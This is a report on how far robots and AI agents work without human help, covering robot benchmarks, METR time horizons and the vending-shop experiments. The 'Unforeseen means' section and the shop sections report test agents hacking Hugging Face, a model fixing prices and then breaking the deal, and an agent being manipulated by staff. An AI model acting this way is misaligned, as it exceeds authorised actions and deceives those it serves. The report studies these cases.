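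*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot on more varied instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two bedrooms. A person gave the robot three to six instructions in a row, and the team measured the share it followed correctly. This measures how well the robot follows instructions more than how independently it acts, since the person did much of the planning. But the team also gave the robot a task it could not do by only repeating its training. In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub, π0.7 did much better than earlier models, which tended to ignore the instruction.

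Physical Intelligence's overall figures for familiar and unfamiliar tasks come from this work. Ai and colleagues say they can't be sure which tasks were truly unfamiliar, because they have so many recordings that some may show similar movements under other labels. Mitchell and Marcus have the same problem when they ask how far language models can go beyond their training data.

In one of these tests, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its training in folding laundry had come from other robots, mostly smaller ones. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten human operators then tried the same job by remote control. They averaged 375 hours' experience with robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms, and they succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. Since people using the same arms did about as well as π0.7, some of the difficulty probably lies in the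 arms and controls, and a better world model wouldn't remove that part. The result is also compatible with Brooks's argument about touch, since operators of such arms usually can't feel what they are holding.

Long tasks that are new to the robot still require a person at first. If someone just tells π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it fails, because the job has several stages and can take five minutes. It does much better when a person talks it through the steps, and nobody has to demonstrate the movements. The team then used records of this coaching to train a second controller to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with the human coach.

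### Learning from practice

The best evidence about longer periods of work comes from Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, who let robots practise individual tasks. During practice, the robot loses one point for every time step until it finishes, and many more if it fails. A second network learns to predict the total loss from the camera images. When things are going well, its prediction *V* is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. After the robot has acted for *N* steps, the training program calculates

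*A* = *V*(after) − *V*(before) − *N*

Suppose the network first predicts 1,000 more steps and then, 50 steps later, predicts only 900. *A* is −900 + 1,000 − 50 = +50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the cup and the prediction rises to 1,200, *A* is −250. The program labels an action good if *A* is above a threshold and bad otherwise. It also labels an operator's movements good when the operator takes over to correct a mistake. The controller learns which movements go with which label, and when the robot is at work, the program always has the controller make the good kind.

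After practice, the robots succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except folding varied laundry, which the team tested with button-up shirts. On the hardest tasks, the failure rate roughly halved. The robots improved at folding T-shirts and shorts without any human corrections, though people still judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Assembling boxes took more help, with each round of practice including 600 unassisted attempts and 360 in which an operator intervened.

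Amin and colleagues also report that the system made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs are impressive, but we can't work out the average time between interventions from them. A robot that needs help at random moments, on average once an hour, will get through two hours without any about 14 per cent of the time. A robot that keeps working for 13 hours may also fail to make some of the drinks. If every drink took 200 seconds and 90 per cent were successful, it would make 234 attempts and fail at about 23.

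Google DeepMind has reported similar success rates. In March 2025 its Gemini Robotics model averaged 79 per cent on six long tasks, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box, after training on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each. It exceeded 70 per cent on seven of eight shorter tasks after at most 100 demonstrations of each. Gemini Robotics 1.5, released that September, added a second model that plans the steps and checks progress. In one demonstration, this model looked up the local recycling rules before the robot sorted rubbish.

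Developers ran all of these tests on their own robots. When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried an openly available version of π0 in 2025, in more than 300 trials with their own objects, it got about 42 per cent of the way through its tasks on average. Much better models have replaced it, but the result is a reason to be careful with figures that no outsider has checked.

### V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories

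The model V-JEPA 2 plans the way LeCun recommends, by predicting which movements will bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) gives results for robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the model's training data.

| Task | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 80% |
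| Pick up a box and place it | 80% | 50% |

Each figure comes from ten trials, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 44 and 97 per cent. Strangely, the robot was better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, though luck may explain part of this. For the longer task, the robot also received three goal pictures, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, so a person had already divided the task into stages.

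The team had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well, and the robot needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is far too slow to catch prey as a cat does. The results support LeCun's claim that a system can control a robot by prediction, even in a new place and after training on little robot data, but π0.7 does far more complicated work.

The two approaches are also becoming more alike. A small world model can generate an image for π0.7 of how the scene should look a few moments later. With these images, the robot got better at following unusual instructions and at folding laundry with the industrial arms. LeCun would probably object to this world model because it generates images, an approach he has argued against for years.

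### An outside test of household tasks

Every team in the BEHAVIOR Challenge gets the same simulated robot and the same chores, which involve skills such as opening, pouring, wiping and slicing. The 2026 contest has 100 tasks in seven houses. Teams can train on 20,000 demonstrations in which people controlled the simulated robot remotely. The average demonstration takes about six minutes, and the robot gets one and a half times as long as people took on each task.

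The BEHAVIOR Challenge scores robots in two ways. Full success, which the table shows, means that the robot met every part of the goal. The Q-score, which determines the ranking, gives partial credit. Under the rule in BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, a robot that puts away three of four plates gets 0.75. Teams can test themselves on public versions of the tasks, but the organisers run the leading entries on hidden versions. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* describes the 2025 winning entry.

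| Entry | Year | Public versions | Hidden versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 2025 | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| The North Star | 2025 | 12.8% | 7.6% |
| The North Star | 2026 | not reported | 48.2% |
| He and colleagues | 2026 | 40.9% | 41.2% |
| Anyverse | 2026 | 45.4% | 32.0% |

The best result on the hidden versions rose from 12.4 to 48.2 per cent in a year, although the new contest had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit. The system from He and colleagues also completed 38.1 per cent of trials on the original 50 tasks in the team's own tests, so easier new tasks don't explain the rise.

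Anyverse's results show why outside tests matter. Its public figure comes from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which reports 454 successes in 1,000 trials for a system with the same name as Anyverse's entry. The entry scored 13 points lower on the hidden versions. The submitted system may have differed from the one in the paper, or the team may have adjusted it to suit the public versions. But a team's own tests aren't always too generous, since the two figures for He and colleagues are almost the same.

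The winning system still failed more than half the time, though its Q-score of 0.683 indicates that it often did much of the job first. Weaker systems failed completely at some chores. The learned controller in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, which placed ninth, got no credit on 8 of the 100 tasks.

The systems in second and third place are *world action models*, which learn to predict future images and the robot's movements together. Their ranking seems to support LeCun's emphasis on prediction. However, He and colleagues cite experiments on a related system, Fast-WAM, in which training on video prediction mattered more than generating predictions while the robot was working. Learning to predict may therefore help a robot mainly by training it to pick out useful information from images, even if it never predicts the results of its actions before it moves.

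Language models did better than LeCun's description of them as "completely helpless" in the physical world suggests. He and his colleagues report that another group used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control the robot, with notes prepared from the demonstrations, and completed 37 per cent of the tasks in one attempt at each. Preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task on average. A controller this slow can work in a simulated kitchen because the simulation can be paused, but in a real kitchen milk would boil over before the robot responded.

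The simulated robots in BEHAVIOR also never wear out, and no child or dog gets in their way. Goldberg's objection that nobody can simulate friction accurately applies here too. The scores are good for comparing methods, but a real robot with the same software might do worse.

### Twenty steps to clear a table

Small failure rates add up over a long chore. Suppose that clearing a table takes 20 steps, that each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and that any failure ruins the whole job. The chance of success is

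0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The robot looks almost perfect at each step but leaves the table uncleared one time in three. Now suppose that it notices a fraction *r* of its failures and puts them right. Each step then succeeds in the end with probability 0.98 + 0.02*r*, and the whole job with probability

(0.98 + 0.02*r*)²⁰

| Share of failures put right | Each step, in the end | Whole table | Average number of tables per failure |
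|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 67% | 3 |
| Half | 99% | 82% | 5 |
| Three-quarters | 99.5% | 90% | 10 |
| Nine-tenths | 99.8% | 96% | 25 |
| 98 per cent | 99.96% | 99.2% | 125 |

The last row describes a robot that notices every failure and tries once more, with the same 98 per cent chance of success. If it clears three tables a day, it needs help about every six weeks instead of every day. To reach 99 per cent without retries, the robot would have to make about 40 times fewer errors at each step.

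Some failures can't be fixed by trying again. If one failure in four breaks a glass or spills wine on the carpet, the robot can correct at most three-quarters of its failures, and its success rate cannot exceed 90 per cent. To avoid such failures, a robot needs some way to predict them, as LeCun argues with his example of the car and the cliff.

The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which they often aren't. He and colleagues mention a study in which finishing one skill didn't guarantee that the robot could begin the next. For example, a robot might put a bowl down successfully, but where its other arm can't reach it.

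Demonstrations often don't show how to recover from mistakes. Robot Learning Collective points out that the 2025 BEHAVIOR training data included only successful attempts, so a robot that missed its grasp had no example of what to do next. He and colleagues partly remedied this with rules, borrowed from that team, that override the controller when it closes the gripper too early. Physical Intelligence's method of practice is a more general remedy.

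### Factories, homes and laboratories

Ordinary factory robots can work for long periods without help because engineers have removed almost everything unexpected from their surroundings. Humanoid robots have started with similar jobs. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The work was useful, but the robots repeated one job with the same few parts. Figure's target was no human interventions during a shift, but we can't tell from the target how many there were. The same month, Agility Robotics announced that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia.

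Homes are much less predictable, and 1X openly relies on people to deal with this. The company began taking orders for its $20,000 NEO home robot in October 2025. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book an employee who sees inside the house through the robot's cameras and controls it remotely. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot before the launch, and an operator controlled everything she saw it do. Loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes. 1X wants to use these remote sessions to teach NEO to work alone.

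Some laboratory machines can work unassisted only on narrow tasks. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes the AutoAnalyzer of 1957, which let one technician run 60 blood tests an hour. Its successors are much faster but still follow fixed sequences, and a stuck cap or a misplaced tube can stop them. Michelle Lee, founder of Medra AI, wants general-purpose arms to use ordinary laboratory equipment instead. She says an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and a normal one costs $2,000. She expects scientists to work beside the robots and correct them as they would a new research assistant.

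Lee told the magazine that Medra would switch to humanoids in three years. Goldberg called this "science fiction" because laboratory work demands so much dexterity. Lee then said that full human dexterity was five to ten years away. Nathan Lepora, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, thinks a laboratory doesn't need humanoids because a good hand on a ceiling-mounted arm would be enough.

How much a robot does alone depends on what people allow as well as on what it can do, and people sometimes keep control even where a machine might manage alone. An opinion article in Observer describes robot dogs that patrol data centres and report anything unusual, while people decide how to respond. It says these robots make no decisions on their own, which can't be quite right if they find their own way around. Their owners have withheld the kind of decision that could hurt someone.

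### Driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis provide the best evidence that a machine can operate among strangers for long periods. They carry passengers through several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and deal with roadworks, cyclists and double-parked vans.

When a car's software can't reliably determine something, such as whether a road is closed, it can send a query to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route. The car normally still drives itself. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, too few to be driving them all.

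This ratio doesn't show how often the cars request help. In 2023 the chief executive of Cruise, a competitor that General Motors has since closed, said that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time, or 12 to 24 minutes in a ten-hour day. Other employees charge and clean the cars and collect those that get stuck.

The system can also run into trouble when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm, and so many requests arrived together that the answers came late. Cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended its service. Each car could handle the situation with a little help, but the fleet depended on few of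 them needing it at the same time.

None of this meets LeCun's standard of a Level 5 car. SAE International, an engineering organisation, defines the levels. At Level 4, a car does all the driving and can bring itself to a safe stop, but only within stated limits, such as certain streets or kinds of weather. At Level 5, it can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4 because they work in areas the company has mapped in detail and tested beforehand. Receiving remote advice doesn't rule out Level 5, because SAE distinguishes advising a car from driving it.

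Waymo limits where it offers rides partly for business reasons, and its cars could probably drive on some roads outside those areas. Still, a teenager who has just passed the driving test can drive through an unfamiliar town, and nobody has shown that a Waymo car could do this safely. LeCun's example is about that kind of flexibility, and more trips within the same cities don't show that the cars have it.

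### Which claims about robots survive

Robots can do many specific jobs mostly on their own, such as driving taxis and making espresso. Trained robots can also work in unfamiliar surroundings, at least for simple tidying, as the three homes and the reversed instructions show.

LeCun's argument against copying demonstrations holds up better. Physical Intelligence achieved its highest success rates by adding practice and corrections, because copying alone was less reliable. But its systems are still vision-language-action models, so calling such models "doomed", as LeCun reportedly did, looks much too strong. He is still right that there is no general household robot. The best BEHAVIOR entry fails more than half of its trials even in simulation, and NEO went on sale with human operators to handle tasks it couldn't do alone. The demonstrations in three homes and on one well-practised espresso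 machine also fall far short of Ellefsen's test of making coffee in a hundred different homes.

These results largely leave Brooks's argument about touch untested. Most of the robots did jobs in which the important contact is visible to a camera, and none had to find something in a bag by feel.

None of these trials included animals, so they can't show whether a robot understands the physical world as well as a rat does. Rats can't load a dishwasher, but they are clearly better at operating for long periods without help, since a wild rat finds food, avoids cats and repairs its nest on its own throughout its life.

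## How much do software agents do without people?

Software agents don't have to handle physical objects, so they avoid the obstacles that stop a robot in a kitchen. The best agents can now complete some programming tasks that take a skilled person two working days. But the companies that build these agents report that people still step in often, and agents that ran a small shop have lost money through mistakes that few shopkeepers would make.

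### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It explains the current version in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. A program can check whether each result is right.
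2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
3. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 and 80 per cent time horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those values.

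The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. We can write it as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Suppose that *h* is two hours and β is 1. The agent then has an 80 per cent chance on a task of 30 minutes, and a 99 per cent chance only on a task of about 73 seconds. An employer who can accept one failure in a hundred could give this agent only tiny jobs. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

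METR warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do, and how long they run depends partly on how long people are willing to leave them unsupervised. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at millions of interactions and found that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, is working for longer without a person.

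On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task, and for many tasks, running it again won't help.

### From minutes to two working days

The first three figures in the table come from METR's January 2026 estimates.

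| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. The 2025 paper reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and a possible acceleration of the trend.

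Nobody knows how far the horizon has grown since. METR warns that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks, and as of August 2026 it had added no model newer than Mythos Preview to its chart. The earlier figures are also rough. METR first put GPT-5 at about 137 minutes, then at 214 after it changed its set of tasks. METR (2026) says that the new estimates generally lie within the old margins of error, so those margins must be wide. In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, lowering its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

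Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the Mythos result as showing that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours, which is the misreading METR warns against. The comparison is also with professionals who had never seen the project before, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code would often be much faster.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with complete instructions, a definite test of success and rarely any involvement from other people. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of only checking whether it passes an automatic test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The horizons grew in a similar way but differed greatly in length. METR expects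 the longest horizon across all paid work to be at least thousands of times the shortest.

### How often people step in at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research department used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. If a workday is eight hours, that is about 25 hours of agent work for every eight hours of human work, so researchers can't be watching every step.

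Over six months, however, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write.

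This is compatible with a long time horizon, because a researcher's request often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, which METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks. In this figure, OpenAI doesn't separate interventions where the agent needed help from those where the researcher changed their mind. An AI system sorted the sessions and left out those with unclear outcomes. The data run from January to July, so the latest models may need less help.

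Anthropic rates AI's role in its own research on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with nobody involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude reached level 4 on 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and level 5 on none of the work that Anthropic measured.

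Level 4 includes a supervisor by definition, so the 26 per cent does not measure work done without people. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, but the rise in six months is too large for generous ratings alone to explain.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. A program checked each action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second program flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and passes about 50 of them to people. So hardly anyone except the researchers who assigned the work sees what a given agent does. An agent can move towards level 5 without becoming more capable if people stop checking its work.

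### Research that no program can score

Working without people is a harder test when nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of a research paper that was not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. Members of the teams that wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

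The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Among the team's colleagues, nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

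The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers had tried first, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a handful of signals that might reveal unfamiliar data, found none that worked well, and concluded that the model's internals contained no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

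The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the people later found, and the agents' own review program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake and spent all its money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Its paper still had most of the same weaknesses.

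Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. And the standard was high, since the original researchers had months and a good doctoral student with six days might have been rejected too. The unspent money and the abandoned ideas are harder to excuse, because the agents had the means to do better and didn't use them.

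Agents do far better when a program can score the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a research task with a measurable goal, on which agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap and two human researchers closed 23 per cent. So agents need people mainly to judge which approach deserves more effort and whether the result is good enough, rather than to carry out the work.

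### A simulated vending machine

Unlike a research project, which ends when the paper is finished, sustained operation has no set end point. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation to study it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which a model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. The model finds suppliers on the web, orders by email, sets prices and asks a second program to fill the machine and collect the cash. It sees only the most recent part of its history, but can save notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

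None of these jobs is difficult. The table shows the final net worth of some of the models, counting cash and unsold stock. Each model had five runs, while the single human volunteer had one.

| Operator | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human volunteer | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The models were unreliable in a way that their average results don't show. In its best run, Claude ran the shop competently, tracking daily sales and identifying that they rose at weekends. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and told the second program to load goods that weren't there. A person would probably have looked in the storeroom or waited a day, but Claude announced that the business had failed and was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account,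 it tried to contact the FBI.

All the models had runs that went wrong in ways like these, and they rarely recovered. Running out of memory doesn't seem to be the cause, because Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model's available history filled up.

A long time horizon doesn't guarantee sustained operation, partly because mistakes can carry over from one job to the next. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because someone could split them among a thousand people. The jobs in a vending business are just as short, but each depends on the others. Today's order determines what the machine can sell next week, and one false belief about a delivery can lead to a series of bad decisions.

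The models in the table are old, and their successors do much better. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI. In a version where three models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026).

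That is far from the best possible result. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy for a single machine could earn about $63,000 in a year, although competition would reduce this. A final balance also reveals little about why an agent succeeded, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out in its survey of such tests. One model might do well by bargaining with suppliers and another by refusing every refund.

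### A real shop with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with real customers, who, unlike simulated ones, may try to trick the shopkeeper for fun. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model's instructions, partly reprinted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it that it owned a vending machine and had to make a profit. The staff called the model Claudius.

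Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. After someone asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Anthropic also describes a night and morning when Claudius seemed to believe it was human and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody knows exactly what caused this or why it stopped.

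Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for its stock, keep customer records and compare prices in a web browser. Losing weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent, acting as its manager, helped much less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because both agents ran on the same model.

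The improvement can't all be credited to the models, because the tools changed at the same time and the staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal had not. When they took over a version of the shop with $1,000 to spend, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism.

Claudius also had a lot of help. People delivered the goods and filled the shelves, which doesn't reflect on its judgement, but a person also had to check every purchase. Colleagues stopped it from hiring a security guard for less than the minimum wage, and from agreeing to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, which a 1958 American law forbids, though few human shopkeepers would have known that. More worryingly, it was easy to persuade. One employee convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole department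 had voted for a particular name for the manager, and it ended up announcing that a member of staff was the new chief executive. Anthropic concludes that the agents still needed a great deal of human support.

### Unforeseen means to a given end

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in 2026 AI agents under test also took unauthorised actions on outside systems, including OpenAI models that hacked the company Hugging Face. These actions don't by themselves show that the agents were acting for their own ends, because an agent can break into a computer to do well on a test. The developers chose the goal but didn't foresee how the agents would pursue it.

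The vending competition is a milder example. In Vending-Bench, a model is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors, then undercut it. Nobody had suggested that it fix prices or break the agreement, but both could serve the goal the designers had set.

Taking away an agent's task can show whether it was trying to break in as a means or as an end. If it stops trying once it has no test to pass, the break-in was a means. If it keeps trying even though this makes it fail its new task, it must be pursuing something else. Even then, the goal might be an accident of training, like that of the network that ran past the coin to the end of the level. Most philosophers who deny that AI has goals of its own would also ask what the system stood to lose.

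Project Vend offers better candidates for an agent's own goals, because some of the agents' behavior did not help them make a profit. Claudius kept giving discounts that cost it money. Anthropic suspects that this came from training the model to be helpful, in which case one goal that people had given it was overriding another. Claudius and its manager also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". This was a real tendency, although nobody had set it as a goal and it sold nothing. However, neither agent showed any sign of planning to continue these conversations or of giving up anything else it was seeking to protect them. Firmer instructions eventually stopped them, so the tendency was less persistent than a cat's efforts to go outside.

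An agent with no goals of its own can still do serious damage, such as breaking into a company's computers, if it pursues an assigned goal by methods its supervisors didn't expect. People have to guard against this whether or not philosophers would call the agent independent.

The line between goals a system sets for itself and goals people give it may become harder to draw. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI plans an automated researcher for 2028 that would set its own research questions. Those questions would still be sub-goals of a project that OpenAI had chosen, but the more of the intermediate goals a system sets, the less its original instruction will explain its behavior.

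## Tests that could decide the matter

Few tests of AI include an animal. In one exception, mice and artificial agents both had to dodge a robot, though the language model in that study got only a few trials. Researchers have proposed more direct comparisons, and a few people have predicted when machines will have certain abilities.

### An artificial beaver

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador, Escola and colleagues proposed the *embodied Turing test*, which extends Turing's original test from typed conversation to animal behaviour. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulated body, passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the living animal's. Each species has its own test. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

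The group would begin with worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates, because biologists already have detailed recordings of how these animals behave. They expect that a machine that reproduces one species' behavior could be adapted to others fairly easily, and that the last step to human intelligence would be comparatively small. Language models have since solved olympiad problems without first learning animals' physical skills, so abstract skills evidently don't require starting with animal behavior, though that may still be the best way to develop physical skills.

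LeCun is one of the 27 people who signed the proposal. If a system built on a language model passed the rat version of the test, he would struggle to maintain that AI understands the physical world less well than a rat does.

Failure would tell us less, because the test requires a system to behave like an animal as well as match its skill. A robot that found hidden food faster than any rat would still fail if it never stopped to groom. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for people in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. A *human-level* system gets as many answers right as people do, while a *human-like* one also shares their mistakes and doubts. Most claims that AI is below a cat or a rat are about its level of skill.

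*The embodied brain* (2026), a review of simulated animals, describes a "virtual rodent" from 2024, a neural network that learned to move a realistic simulated rat body by imitating recordings of real rats. The network's activity predicted activity in two movement areas of real rats' brains, even though nobody had trained it to do that. But because it learned by copying rats' movements, moving like a rat isn't evidence that it could cope with a new maze.

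*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) addresses the unequal experience of animals and machines. Researchers raise newborn chicks in a controlled environment, give a machine the same environment, and compare what each learns to recognise. If a network that started from random weights did as well as the chicks, people could no longer credit evolution with giving the animals a head start in object recognition.

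### Running a fly from its wiring diagram

A more literal way to build an artificial animal is to copy a real animal's nervous system. A *connectome* is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *simulation*, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an *emulation*, which does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation of the writer. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

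The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, yet models of it still reproduce only specific behaviours. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect and how often, but not how strongly or how fast. Recordings could supply some of this information, but nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

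According to Carboncopies, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly in March 2026, and its chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies called for agreed criteria for success. The model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon Systems says it joined existing models of the fly's brain and visual system to a published simulated body with 87 joints.

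Two weeks later, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a good reason for caution in *The digital sphinx*, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. They took a network based on the worm's connectome and trained a second network to turn its activity into movements of a fly's body, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the trained network, not from the worm's wiring. A walking fly is therefore poor evidence that the brain model behind it is right. The same doubt applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the fly's connectome into a controller, unless a scrambled connectome with the same training does worse.

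In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the complete nervous systems of a female and a male fly, about 160,000 neurons each, in simulated bodies, then repeated the experiments with scrambled wiring. Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend the proboscis, the tube they feed with, in every run. The neuron that drives this movement stopped firing when he shuffled connections across the whole nervous system, but kept firing when he shuffled them only among cells of the same type. The response evidently depends on which types of cell are connected rather than on which individual cells are.

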